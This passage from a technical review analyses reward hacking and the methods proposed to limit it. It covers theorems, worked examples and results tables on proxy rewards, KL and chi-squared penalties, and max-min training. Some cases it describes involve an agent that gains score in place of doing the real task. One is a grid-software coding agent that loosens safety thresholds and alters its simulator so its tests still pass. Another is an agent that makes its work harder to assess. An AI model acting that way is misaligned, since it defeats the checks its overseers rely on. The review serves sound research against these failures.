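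They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward for the attic and bedroom alone is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. When this reward ranks one set of rooms above another, the difference is at least 1, and the omitted kitchen can at most cancel it. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. Wrong weights can be harmless too. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, equal rewards for all three are unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, equal rewards are hackable, because they rank the attic and bedroom above the kitchen alone, which is worth more.

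The safe cases are no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing. The reward for the attic and bedroom gives this policy 0.5, which is also its value to the owner. A policy of cleaning only the kitchen is worth 1 to the owner but gets 0 from the reward, so the reward ranks it below the attic policy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If the robot can use any random policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The argument is simplest for a robot that can toss a coin at the start and stick to the result:

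1. If two rewards never disagree about a pair of policies, and neither is constant, some policy is best under both and another is worst under both.
2. By tossing a biased coin between the best and the worst, the robot can achieve any value in between.
3. Take any other policy. Some bias of the coin matches its true reward, and some bias matches its proxy reward.
4. If these two biases differed, a coin with a bias halfway between them would beat the policy on one reward and lose to it on the other, which contradicts step 1.
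5. The biases are therefore equal for every policy, so both rewards produce the same ranking.

The theorem still holds for just the policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or just those that are nearly deterministic. But a finite list of policies always allows some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. Language models draw their outputs at random and training adjusts their probabilities gradually, so the theorem is more relevant to them than the result for finite lists.

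This result is a weaker warning than it may appear, because the definition counts pairs of policies that training would never reach. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way, as Skalse and colleagues point out, so it hardly matters that its reward gives no credit for this. They describe their definition as arguably too strict and stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a less demanding definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. By this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. A proxy can rank many pairs of policies wrongly and still not be hackable in this sense.

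### Why unmeasured qualities get too little effort

Wang and Huang adapt the multitask model of Holmstrom and Milgrom to AI systems. They start from five axioms:

1. An output has N qualities, where N is at least 2.
2. The evaluation measures only K of them, where K is smaller than N.
3. The agent's division of effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a fixed total amount of effort.
5. An agent with T tools has at least T qualities, plus one for some fixed fraction α of the possible pairs of tools.

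Effort on each quality has diminishing returns. The designer gives quality i a weight of w_i, and the evaluation gives it a weight of r_i if it measures that quality. The agent behaves as if it maximised a sum of the qualities with these effective weights:

measured quality: λ·r_i + (1 − λ)·w_i

unmeasured quality: (1 − λ)·w_i

The number λ is the extent to which the evaluation, rather than the designer's priorities, drives the agent's behaviour. The agent may already follow those priorities to some degree, but at λ = 1 it responds only to the score. Wang and Huang propose estimating λ by comparing how an agent behaves with and without evaluation.

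The main proof compares the best division of a fixed amount of effort with the agent's division. In the best division, a little more effort would add the same value whichever quality it went to. The agent also equalises these returns, but it calculates them with its effective weights instead of the true weights. The ratio of effective to true weight is 1 − λ for an unmeasured quality. For a measured quality it is 1 − λ + λ·r_i/w_i, which is always larger.

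Suppose the agent put more effort into an unmeasured quality than it would under the best division. Diminishing returns would make the last unit of effort there less productive than it should be. The agent equalises returns, so its effort on every quality with the same or a higher ratio would also have to exceed the best amount. No quality has a lower ratio, so the agent would be putting too much effort into every quality, which is impossible because its total effort is fixed. Unmeasured qualities therefore get too little effort.

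### How much the neglect costs

The proof gives the direction of the error but not the size of the loss. To calculate the loss, let each quality's output be the square root of the effort spent on it, with a total effort of 1 and a true weight of 1 for each quality. The evaluation measures one quality, with r = 1, and λ is 0.9. The effective weight is then 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 for the measured quality and 0.1 for each of the others.

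With square-root output, the agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights. If there are two qualities, the measured one gets 1/1.01, or 99% of the effort. Total output is √0.99 + √0.01, or about 1.09. An even division would give 2 × √0.5, or 1.41, so the agent reaches 77% of the best outcome. The same calculation for longer lists of qualities gives:

| Qualities | Coverage | Effort on the measured quality | Outcome at λ = 0.9 | Outcome at λ = 1 |
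|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 99% | 77% | 71% |
| 10 | 10% | 92% | 58% | 32% |
| 100 | 1% | 50% | 77% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9% | 96% | 3% |

At λ = 0.9, the outcome is worst with 11 qualities, at 57.5% of the best outcome. It improves as more qualities are added, even though coverage keeps falling. Effort on the one measured quality has diminishing returns, so the agent puts only a limited amount into it. The agent divides the rest correctly among the unmeasured qualities because it undervalues them all by the same factor. The absolute loss also rises and then falls, from 0.32 with two qualities to 2.27 with a hundred and 1.19 with a thousand.

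This contradicts part of Wang and Huang's second proposition, at least if distortion means lost value. They claim that an agent with enough tools has greater distortion than any system with a given level of coverage. Their proof relies on distortion growing steadily as coverage falls, and they cite their main result for this. But that result only compares the agent with the ideal and doesn't show how the gap changes with coverage.

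The loss also need not grow when the evaluation measures fewer of a fixed number of qualities. With ten qualities and λ = 0.5, the agent reaches 98.8% of the best outcome when the evaluation measures nine, 94.9% when it measures five, and 96.5% when it measures one. For an agent that already follows the designer's priorities fairly well, measuring a moderate number of qualities can do more harm than measuring very few.

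The claim does hold in the example when λ = 1. The agent then puts everything into the measured quality and reaches 1/√N of the best outcome, which falls towards zero as N grows. With a thousand qualities, the agent reaches 3% of the best outcome at λ = 1 and 96% at λ = 0.9. So the pessimistic conclusion depends on how closely the agent follows the designer's priorities when it isn't rewarded for doing so.

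### Predicting which qualities suffer

Wang and Huang call the ratio of effective to true weight the distortion index, and propose that developers calculate it before deployment. Experts or users would supply the true weights. The effective weights would come from the reward model's gradient, which shows how much the score changes when one quality improves slightly. According to the paper, a measured quality gets too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if below 1.

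The worked example shows that this threshold is wrong. With two qualities, the measured one has an index of exactly 1, yet it gets 99% of the effort when it should get 50%. If r falls to 0.5, its index is 0.55 and it still gets 97%. The opposite error can occur when there are three equally valuable qualities and the evaluation measures two of them, with weights of 2 and 4. These two have indices of 1.9 and 3.7, and the unmeasured one has 0.1. The quality with an index of 1.9 gets 21% of the effort when it should get a third.

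Multiplying every effective weight by the same number would not change the agent's choice, so only the relative sizes of the indices can matter. The proof that the quality with the lowest index gets too little effort also works in reverse, so the quality with the highest index gets too much. Whether a quality in between gets too much or too little depends on how quickly returns diminish. In the square-root model with equal true weights, a quality gets too much effort when its squared index is above the average squared index. Wang and Huang's prediction of flattery still holds after this correction if user satisfaction has the highest index. A developer can rank the indices without knowing λ, because the order depends only on r_i/w_i, with unmeasured qualities last.

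*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, includes a simplified index that leaves out the weights. The user lists the qualities that matter and the tests that check each one. If two tests each cover half of a quality, the library counts their combined coverage as 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%, and compares this with the coverage of the best-covered quality. The index can help find gaps in an evaluation, but a well-covered quality could still have a badly wrong weight.

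### What happens when an agent gets more tools

Wang and Huang argue that the share of qualities an evaluation covers falls towards zero as an agent gains tools. An agent can use each tool well or badly, and the same is true of many combinations, because the output of one tool may be the wrong input for another. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, and every quality costs at least some minimum amount to check, the share covered shrinks.

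For example, suppose that one in five pairs of tools interacts and that the developer can run only one check per tool. With 10 tools, there are 10 + 9 = 19 qualities, and the checks cover 53% of them. With 100 tools, there are 100 + 990 = 1,090 qualities, and the checks cover 9%.

The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on the fraction of interacting pairs staying constant. If each new tool interacted with only a few others, the number of qualities would grow in proportion to the number of tools, and coverage could stay level. The count also gives a rare interaction between two minor tools the same weight as the correctness of the whole result. Wang and Huang acknowledge that the number of qualities depends on how an analyst divides them up. As a better test, they propose giving one model toolsets of different sizes and measuring how well it does on qualities the evaluation doesn't cover.

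Until someone runs such a test, formulas for the effect of tools are guesses. The formula in *reward-lens* multiplies the index by about 6.6 for an agent with ten tools and caps the result at 1. Any quality with an initial index above about 0.15 gets the maximum, so the formula cannot distinguish moderate gaps from severe ones.

### Whether a single number is the problem

A developer might use one reward model to judge the whole attempt instead of listing interactions. According to Wang and Huang, such a model still has K = 1 because it outputs a single number, however complex it is inside. They argue that the agent can then improve in only one direction in the space of qualities, the one in which the score rises fastest, and that all directions at right angles to it are uncontrolled.

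But one direction can include every quality, because a score that adds up ten qualities with the right weights rises fastest when all ten improve. In the square-root example, an agent that maximises this score divides its effort evenly and reaches 100% of the best outcome, even at λ = 1. The directions at right angles are trades that leave the score unchanged, such as slightly more accuracy for slightly less clarity. If the weights are correct, the designer is indifferent to those trades. The agent in Wang and Huang's main model already maximises a single weighted sum, so K has to be the number of qualities that affect the score, however many numbers the evaluator reports.

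Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, similarly argues that a single score can rank outputs perfectly for a particular task, and that the danger arises when information is missing or misvalued and an optimiser can exploit this. In one of Wahi's cases, an edited prompt raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by using vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. The judge gave too much credit for wording, and reporting that score separately would not have corrected the mistake.

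Some faults in a reward remain whatever weights the designer chooses. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) studies rewards that depend only on broad features of an output. Suppose a designer wants a reading list with five genetics papers and five ecology papers, but can reward only relevance to medicine and relevance to conservation. A genetics paper adds 1 to medicine, an ecology paper adds 1 to conservation, and a general biology textbook adds 0.6 to each. The list she wants scores 5 on each feature, but ten textbooks score 6 on each, so any reward that rises with the two features will favour the textbooks.

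She could instead reward one copy of the model for medicine and another for conservation, then combine their lists. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan prove general conditions under which combining copies produces outputs that no single reward could. Their rewards represent instructions in a prompt, so the result concerns what a reward can express, not what happens when a model is trained on it.

Some goals also cannot be expressed exactly by a single number. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) responds to the view that one reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. Goals with a fixed limit are a difficult case for that view. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) gives the example of gathering food while keeping risk within a survival budget.

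Suppose that foraging brings 1 unit of food with a 20% risk of injury, staying home brings neither, and the risk must not exceed 10%. The best policy is to forage half the time. If foraging earns a reward of a and staying home earns b, the expected reward is p·a + (1 − p)·b, where p is the chance of foraging. This is highest at p = 1 if a is larger and at p = 0 if b is larger. If they are equal, every p is equally good, so no choice of a and b makes p = 1/2 the only best policy. Adding a KL penalty can, because the penalty is not linear in p, but the developer would have to tune it to get p = 1/2. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports a proof by Miura that rewards with several components can express strictly more goals than a single number can.

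*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a reward function can represent only goals that are comparable and commensurable, meaning that the designer can rank any two outcomes and say how much of one quality would make up for a loss of another. A designer who thinks no amount of clarity makes up for a dangerous medical error can't express that view by giving the error an ordinary weight.

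Even a correct total leaves out information the model could learn from. Suppose one answer is accurate but unreadable, another is clear but wrong, and both score 0.5. If these are the only two answers in a GRPO group, both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. Separate scores would show that the first was better on accuracy and the second on clarity. Over many groups, a correct total still favours both qualities, because improving either one raises the score when the other stays the same. But learning is slower and noisier, and the developer gets less warning when one quality falls while another rises. Developers can test how much this matters through training runs with several reward signals.

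### When a fixed objective becomes catastrophic

In Wang and Huang's model, a poor result means that effort goes to the wrong qualities. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers results worse than those of an agent that knows nothing. It studies objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. The designer fixes the objective in advance, and a very capable agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected score.

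Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as an expected value below a chosen threshold between two baselines. The first baseline is the best value a policy can achieve without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A robot with random settings falls over and does little harm, so this baseline is close to the value of the world as it already is. The second is the value when a capable agent maximises an objective that contains no information about the designer's wishes. They expect this to be far lower, because the agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary score.

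Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its objective depends on the number of power cuts and on whether its code passes tests in a simulator. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns triggered by sensors, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds to have fewer of them. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. An incompetent agent would probably fail to do this because it would struggle to get any change accepted.

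The main theorem gives a minimum for how much information the objective must contain about the true reward if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) × KL(threshold ‖ low baseline)

Here p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome. The KL term compares two biased coins, one that comes up heads with a probability equal to the threshold and one with a probability slightly above the value from an arbitrary objective. This term roughly measures how hard it is to identify one safe outcome. The factor 1/p appears because any particular safe outcome will probably be impossible, so the objective has to cover many alternatives.

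Marklund and colleagues suggest that one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes to specify, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. The formula can give much smaller figures. With a threshold of 0.5 and a low baseline of 0.01, the KL term is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the objective needs 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. For the KL term alone to reach a terabyte, the low baseline would need almost five trillion zeros after the decimal point. The requirement is prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare or p is far smaller than one in a billion.

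The theorem also assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about a nearly identical one. Real preferences are not like that. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes that all have the same reward, and argue that the factor 1/p would remain just as large. But their argument uses the extreme case where the outcomes in a group are either all possible or all impossible. If a group instead has 1,000 outcomes, each independently possible with a probability of 0.001, at least one is possible 63% of the time, and the factor falls from 1,000 to 1.6. Whether the theorem applies therefore depends heavily on how well an objective generalises from one outcome to others.

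They also prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law, that an agent can do better than an uninformed one when a KL penalty keeps it close to the best uninformed policies. However little information the designer can provide, some objective and penalty strength will raise the expected result above the uninformed baseline, as long as those policies are not always equally good. A rough objective is enough to choose among ordinary ways of behaving, but an extreme outcome usually requires a policy that exploits detailed knowledge of the environment.

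This supports common practices such as penalising drift from the reference policy and stopping training early, but it doesn't establish how strong the penalty should be. Marklund and colleagues see more promise in an objective that keeps changing as the agent asks questions and the designer reacts to what it does. This is similar to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's setup, in which a person revises the reward. Marklund and colleagues leave open how far the theorem applies to a model that has finished training and no longer explicitly maximises anything.

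### The assumptions that carry the results

Whether leaving a quality out of the reward can cause unlimited harm depends on how far that quality can fall. In the square-root example, a neglected quality at worst contributes nothing. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, it can keep falling towards a floor that may be very low. Poor formatting in a coding model's work is probably closer to the square-root example, because it does little harm beyond making the code tedious to read. An omitted safety requirement is closer to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because deleting a single database may do more harm than all the successful repairs did good.

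Neglect also requires that qualities compete for something scarce. Early in reward training, an AI model may have room to improve on several qualities at once, so an unmeasured quality could improve too, though more slowly than under a complete reward. Wang and Huang allow for effort that improves more than one quality, such as careful reasoning that makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. They argue that this reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it unless every unmeasured quality changes perfectly in step with a measured one.

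Wang and Huang's formulas assume that λ stays constant. This assumption matters because the results at λ = 0.9 and λ = 1 are very different, and it may be wrong. If training on a score gradually weakens good habits that the score doesn't count, λ will rise during the run, and a measurement from before training will be too optimistic. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot is at λ = 1 from the start, because it has no connection to the person's wishes apart from the reward.

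All of these models also assume that the agent cannot weaken the evaluation. Wang and Huang conjecture that, above some level of capability, an agent would gain more by making its work hard to assess than by improving it, so that a more capable agent could leave the designer worse off. They have not proved that such a threshold exists in general, because they have not shown that the net benefit of manipulation rises steadily with capability.

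## Reward designs with worst-case guarantees

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot maximises the reward it is given, even if that reward is incomplete. Other methods allow for errors in the reward and choose a policy that performs acceptably for any error within stated limits. Carroll's principal plans in a similar way for actions she doesn't know about, but in these methods the true reward is unknown.

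### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer writes a reward with particular situations in mind, so it is good evidence of what she wants only in those situations. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses this observation to infer a probability distribution over the true rewards she may have had in mind, given the reward she wrote and the environment she wrote it for.

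In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She considers only maps with dirt, grass and targets. Once deployed, the robot encounters lava, which her reward doesn't cover. If it follows the reward literally, it drives straight through the lava.

The method assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps taken and the squares of each terrain crossed. If Alice's true weights are w, the chance that she writes a particular reward is

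P(written reward | w) ∝ exp(β · w·φ)

The vector φ lists the average feature counts that the robot would produce on the training maps if it optimised the written reward, so w·φ is the true value of that behaviour. A higher β means a more skilled designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w. Calculating this exactly would require solving a planning problem for every reward Alice could have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. One approximation treats the written reward as if it were β demonstrations of good driving on the training maps.

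Those maps contain no lava, so the lava count in φ is zero for every reward Alice could have written. Her choice is therefore equally consistent with every possible weight on lava, and the distribution over that weight stays as wide as it was at the start. Suppose the weight could be −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability, and each step costs 1. The direct route takes 4 steps and crosses one square of lava, while a detour takes 8 steps and is worth −8 whatever the weight. The direct route is worth −4 on average, so a robot that maximised expected reward would cross the lava. But it is worth −14 in the worst case, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour.

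Worst-case planning needs a point of comparison, because rewards have no natural zero. If the encoding gives one route a score of zero under every possible reward, the planner chooses that route unless another scores above zero under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several points of comparison, and the average feature counts from the training maps worked best. Taking the worst case separately at each step also helped. They suspect this is because the robot has only a sample of possible rewards, which may not include one that is the worst for every kind of terrain at once.

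The experiments tested four versions of the problem on small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The outcome measured was the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

- In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava.
- In another, it had two sensors that agreed on the training maps. On the test maps, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other.
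- A harder version had no lava indicator. The robot received 50 numerical readings for each square, and the designer fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and targets.
- The hardest version passed the same readings through a classifier that knew only those three terrains.

A robot using the method entered lava less often than one that optimized the reward as written. The method did about as well with raw readings as in the two simpler versions. All the methods did much worse with the classifier, which sometimes labelled lava as a target before the reward was calculated.

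Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. If the strange square in the example were worth +10, the direct route would earn 6 points, and the cautious robot would lose 14 points by going round. They expect follow-up questions to the designer to solve this problem. Their method also needs a set of possible rewards that includes one close to the true reward, and they tested it only with linear rewards on simple maps.

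### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) replace the distribution over rewards with a single number, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward in situations that normally arise under the reference policy.

One of their environments is a traffic simulator where a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers. The true reward is a short commute for everyone, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, the two are correlated. A policy trained on speed alone learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp for good, so the correlation in ordinary traffic gives almost no information about this behaviour.

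The occupancy measure makes this precise. It is the share of time that a policy spends in each combination of situation and action, with later steps counting for less:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the expected sum of γ^t over the steps t at which the policy is in situation s and takes action a

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A policy's average reward is the sum of the rewards for all state-action combinations, each weighted by its share of the time. A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 when each combination is weighted by the reference policy's occupancy measure. Reward hacking here means getting a lower true reward than the reference policy.

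This definition rules out absurd proxies, such as the true reward multiplied by −1. It also lets the proxy be wrong by any amount in situations that the reference policy never visits. That fits the traffic example better than an older assumption in robust reinforcement learning, which limits the size of the error in every situation.

### The chi-squared penalty

A correlation under the reference policy still limits the harm a new policy can do, as long as the new policy doesn't drift too far. Laidlaw and colleagues measure drift by the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures:

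χ² = Σ (μ_new − μ_ref)² / μ_ref

Let P and T be the proxy and the true reward, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The quantity P − rT then has a variance of 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Applied to P − rT, and rearranged, this gives

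true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))

with both gains in standard deviations. Training can therefore maximise the proxy minus a penalty on √χ². The theory sets the strength of the penalty at √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, so a better proxy needs a weaker penalty.

The usual KL penalty is much weaker than the χ² penalty for rare behaviour. Suppose the reference policy does something 0.1% of the time, and training raises this to 10%. The KL divergence is 0.37 and χ² is 9.8. If the behaviour started at 0.001%, the same rise to 10% gives a KL divergence of 0.83 and a χ² of 1,000. The proxy is least trustworthy for behaviour that the reference policy rarely produced, so the steeper χ² penalty is better suited to the problem.

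The penalty also has to apply to occupancy, because small changes in action can accumulate. Suppose training raises a policy's chance of leaving a safe state from 1% to 2% per step. Its actions look almost the same, but the chance that it has left the safe state within 100 steps rises from 63% to 87%. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step pushed blood glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

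### Results in five environments

Their method, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), estimates drift with a second neural network, the discriminator, which learns to tell the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. They compared it with penalties on actions in five environments:

- In the traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed.
- A policy in a pandemic simulator sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits the political cost.
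- In the diabetes simulator, the proxy counts the cost of treatment, and the true reward measures the patient's health.
- A chatbot learns from a small reward model, and a larger one stands in for the true reward.
- On a small grid, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also pays it to stand in a sprinkler, where every plant appears to be watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

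| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Diabetes | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, χ² on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as on actions | 9.17 |
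| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy without a penalty led to reward hacking in all five environments. The standard KL penalty on actions prevented most of the damage, but the pandemic and diabetes policies were only about as good as the reference policy. The occupancy penalty improved on the reference policy in every environment where the two penalties differ.

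Most of the improvement in the diabetes simulator came from measuring occupancy. A KL penalty on occupancy reached −48.9, almost as good as chi-squared. In the pandemic simulator, the best result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on how often the policy reached each state, ignoring its actions. For the chatbot, chi-squared's advantage over KL was small compared with the variation between runs, since the KL result had a standard deviation of 0.27.

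These results also use the best strength for each type of penalty, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose by looking at the true reward, and a developer can't do that. For the occupancy penalty, they tried strengths from 1 down to 0.01 times the proxy's standard deviation. The theory recommends the weakest of these only for a correlation of 0.99995, so a policy trained with a weak penalty may do well without a positive guarantee.

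### Training against the worst possible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same correlation but calculate the worst case exactly. They consider every true reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy under the reference policy, find the one under which the new policy does worst, and train the policy to do as well as possible under that reward. They solve the problem with Lagrange multipliers, but a shorter argument leads to the same formula:

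1. Rescale the rewards as before. Any true reward with correlation r has the form T = rP + √(1 − r²)·Q, where Q is uncorrelated with the proxy and also has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. If the new policy raises the average of P by g, the rP part of the true reward rises by r·g.
3. Raising P by g requires a drift of at least g². A policy achieves this minimum by making each situation more or less common in proportion to its proxy score.
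4. Any remaining drift, χ² − g², favours some situations over others for reasons unrelated to the proxy. It can lower the average of Q by at most √(χ² − g²), which happens when Q is low exactly where this drift leads.

The guarantee is therefore

true gain ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

Suppose half of a coding model's attempts pass the tests before reward training, and passing has a correlation of 0.6 with the true reward. After training, every attempt passes. That is a proxy gain of one standard deviation, so the guarantee is 0.6 − 0.8 × √(χ² − 1). The drift, χ², is 1 if the model still draws on the half of its former attempts that passed, in the same proportions, and higher if it keeps only some of its old ways of passing.

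| Share of former attempts it draws on | χ² | Max-min guarantee | Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | +0.60 | +0.33 |
| 44% | 1.25 | +0.20 | +0.18 |
| 39% | 1.56 | 0 | 0 |
| 33% | 2 | −0.20 | −0.22 |
| 10% | 9 | −1.66 | −2.33 |

The model passes every test in all five rows. In the last row, it relies on one approach that made up a tenth of its earlier attempts, such as copying a published fix. The true reward could be −1.66 for this approach, +1.17 for other passing attempts and −0.60 for failures. These values correlate with passing at exactly 0.6, so the correlation alone can't rule them out.

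For any r and any positive g, both guarantees reach zero at the same drift, so the same policies count as safe from reward hacking under both formulas. The max-min formula gives a higher guarantee for the safe policies. It also trades off proxy gain against drift differently, so training can lead to a different policy.

### How the max-min method performed

Liu and colleagues tested the method in the same five environments, with five runs each. Max-min training produced better worst-case returns than ORPO in every environment, which is partly to be expected, since it maximises worst-case return and ORPO doesn't. Liu and colleagues claim only that their policies remain competitive on the stand-in for the true reward. They left runs that entered situations the reference policy never visited out of the worst-case figures, so those figures don't cover behaviour for which the theory gives no guarantee.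 They reported separately how much time each policy spent in those situations.

Their average-case test is more independent of the training objective. For the traffic and pandemic simulators, they drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations and scored the trained policies on all of them. Max-min policies had the highest average score and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. The differences in average score shrank as the correlation fell.

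They also found a fault in the original ORPO code. The discriminator received so few updates that its error in the traffic simulator stayed near 1.4, the score a network would get by guessing. A perfect discriminator would also score 1.4 if the two policies behaved identically, but the ORPO policies still entered situations that the reference policy never did. With a properly trained discriminator, ORPO had better worst-case returns and spent much less time in such situations. Some of the max-min method's advantage over the original ORPO may therefore come from better estimates of drift. The fault also makes ORPO's results weaker evidence for its theory, because the traffic penalty may not have measured drift accurately.

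A linear variant of the method tries to make the worst case less extreme by considering only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, with no negative weights. The worst-case weights show which part of the proxy a policy is most likely to exploit, and a developer can use them to revise the proxy. This variant did best when Liu and colleagues measured the worst case over the features it had trained with. They also scored the policies on features from the true reward, some of which were missing from the proxy, such as the political cost of a lockdown. The linear variant did worse on this test, while the general method hardly changed. Knowing the features therefore helps only if the list is nearly complete, and proxies are often wrong because the list is incomplete. Liu and colleagues left the variant out of the diabetes and chatbot experiments, where the rewards had only one feature.

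### Whether the correlation is known

Both guarantees depend on the correlation r. In the coding example with χ² at 1.25, a correlation of 0.6 guarantees a gain of 0.20. If the correlation is really 0.4, a loss of 0.06 is possible.

A developer could ask experts to score a sample of the reference policy's outputs and compare their scores with the proxy. With 100 outputs and a measured correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.46 to 0.71, and the guarantee at the lower end would be almost zero. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a learned reward model's average squared error is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 1 − ε. Checking that error also requires a sample of true rewards, and the experts' scores may themselves be only a proxy.

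Liu and colleagues concede that there is no principled way to choose r. They trained with several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for diabetes and 0.4 for the other two. A developer could follow this procedure because it doesn't use the true reward, but couldn't use it to check whether the chosen value is correct. For any policy that beats the reference policy on the proxy, assuming a higher r automatically raises the calculated guarantee.

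### Situations the reference policy never visits

If the new policy does something the reference policy never does, χ² is infinite and the guarantee disappears. The true reward could assign any value to that behaviour without affecting the correlation.

In principle, the penalty should keep a policy out of unvisited situations, but the discriminator learns from a finite sample and can miss rare behaviour. Liu and colleagues found no unvisited situations in the pandemic and diabetes simulators, but they suggest that the discriminator may have failed to detect them, which they regard as an open problem. Their theory also implies that more data would help only slowly. The main part of the error in the estimated drift shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving that part takes 16 times as much data.

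### What caution costs

A worst-case method can reject a policy that improves both the proxy and the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for any correlation below 1 between the two, there are cases where such a policy exists but no policy has a guarantee above zero.

A chatbot can illustrate the construction for r = 0.5. Three kinds of exchange are equally common under the reference policy: good answers to ordinary questions, bad answers to ordinary questions, and replies to questions that nobody can answer. Their true rewards are 1, −1 and 0, and the proxy gives them 1, 0 and −1. A policy that answers every ordinary question well gains 0.82 standard deviations of true reward, but the max-min formula allows for a loss of 0.41, so the method would leave the reference policy unchanged.

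The proxy in this case ranks good answers above bad ones. The correlation is low only because the proxy scores answers to unanswerable questions too low, and the policy can't change how often users ask those questions. If the developer subtracts each question's average score from both rewards, the correlation rises to 1 and the formula guarantees the full gain. GRPO makes a similar subtraction when it compares responses to the same prompt. Measuring the correlation within prompts would make sense for a chatbot, because a correlation across prompts can make a good proxy look poor.

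Laidlaw and colleagues reply that the penalty still prevents reward hacking when no improvement can be guaranteed, and that their experiments show real gains. Their occupancy penalty achieved about 84% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic simulator and 86% in the diabetes simulator, but only 11% in the pandemic simulator. The pandemic proxy omits political cost, which may explain part of the shortfall. These percentages are approximate because training on the true reward doesn't always find the best policy. On the tomato grid, for example, the penalised policy beat the one trained on the true reward.

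Liu and colleagues propose the linear variant to address excessive caution. They also considered training on the average of many sampled rewards, which would be less pessimistic, but a small sample might miss important errors and a large one would slow training.

### From small simulators to language models

The simulators have a known true reward and compact descriptions of each situation, such as the positions of cars or a patient's glucose level. These descriptions make drift easier to estimate. Language models differ from the simulators in ways that help with some of these problems and make others worse.

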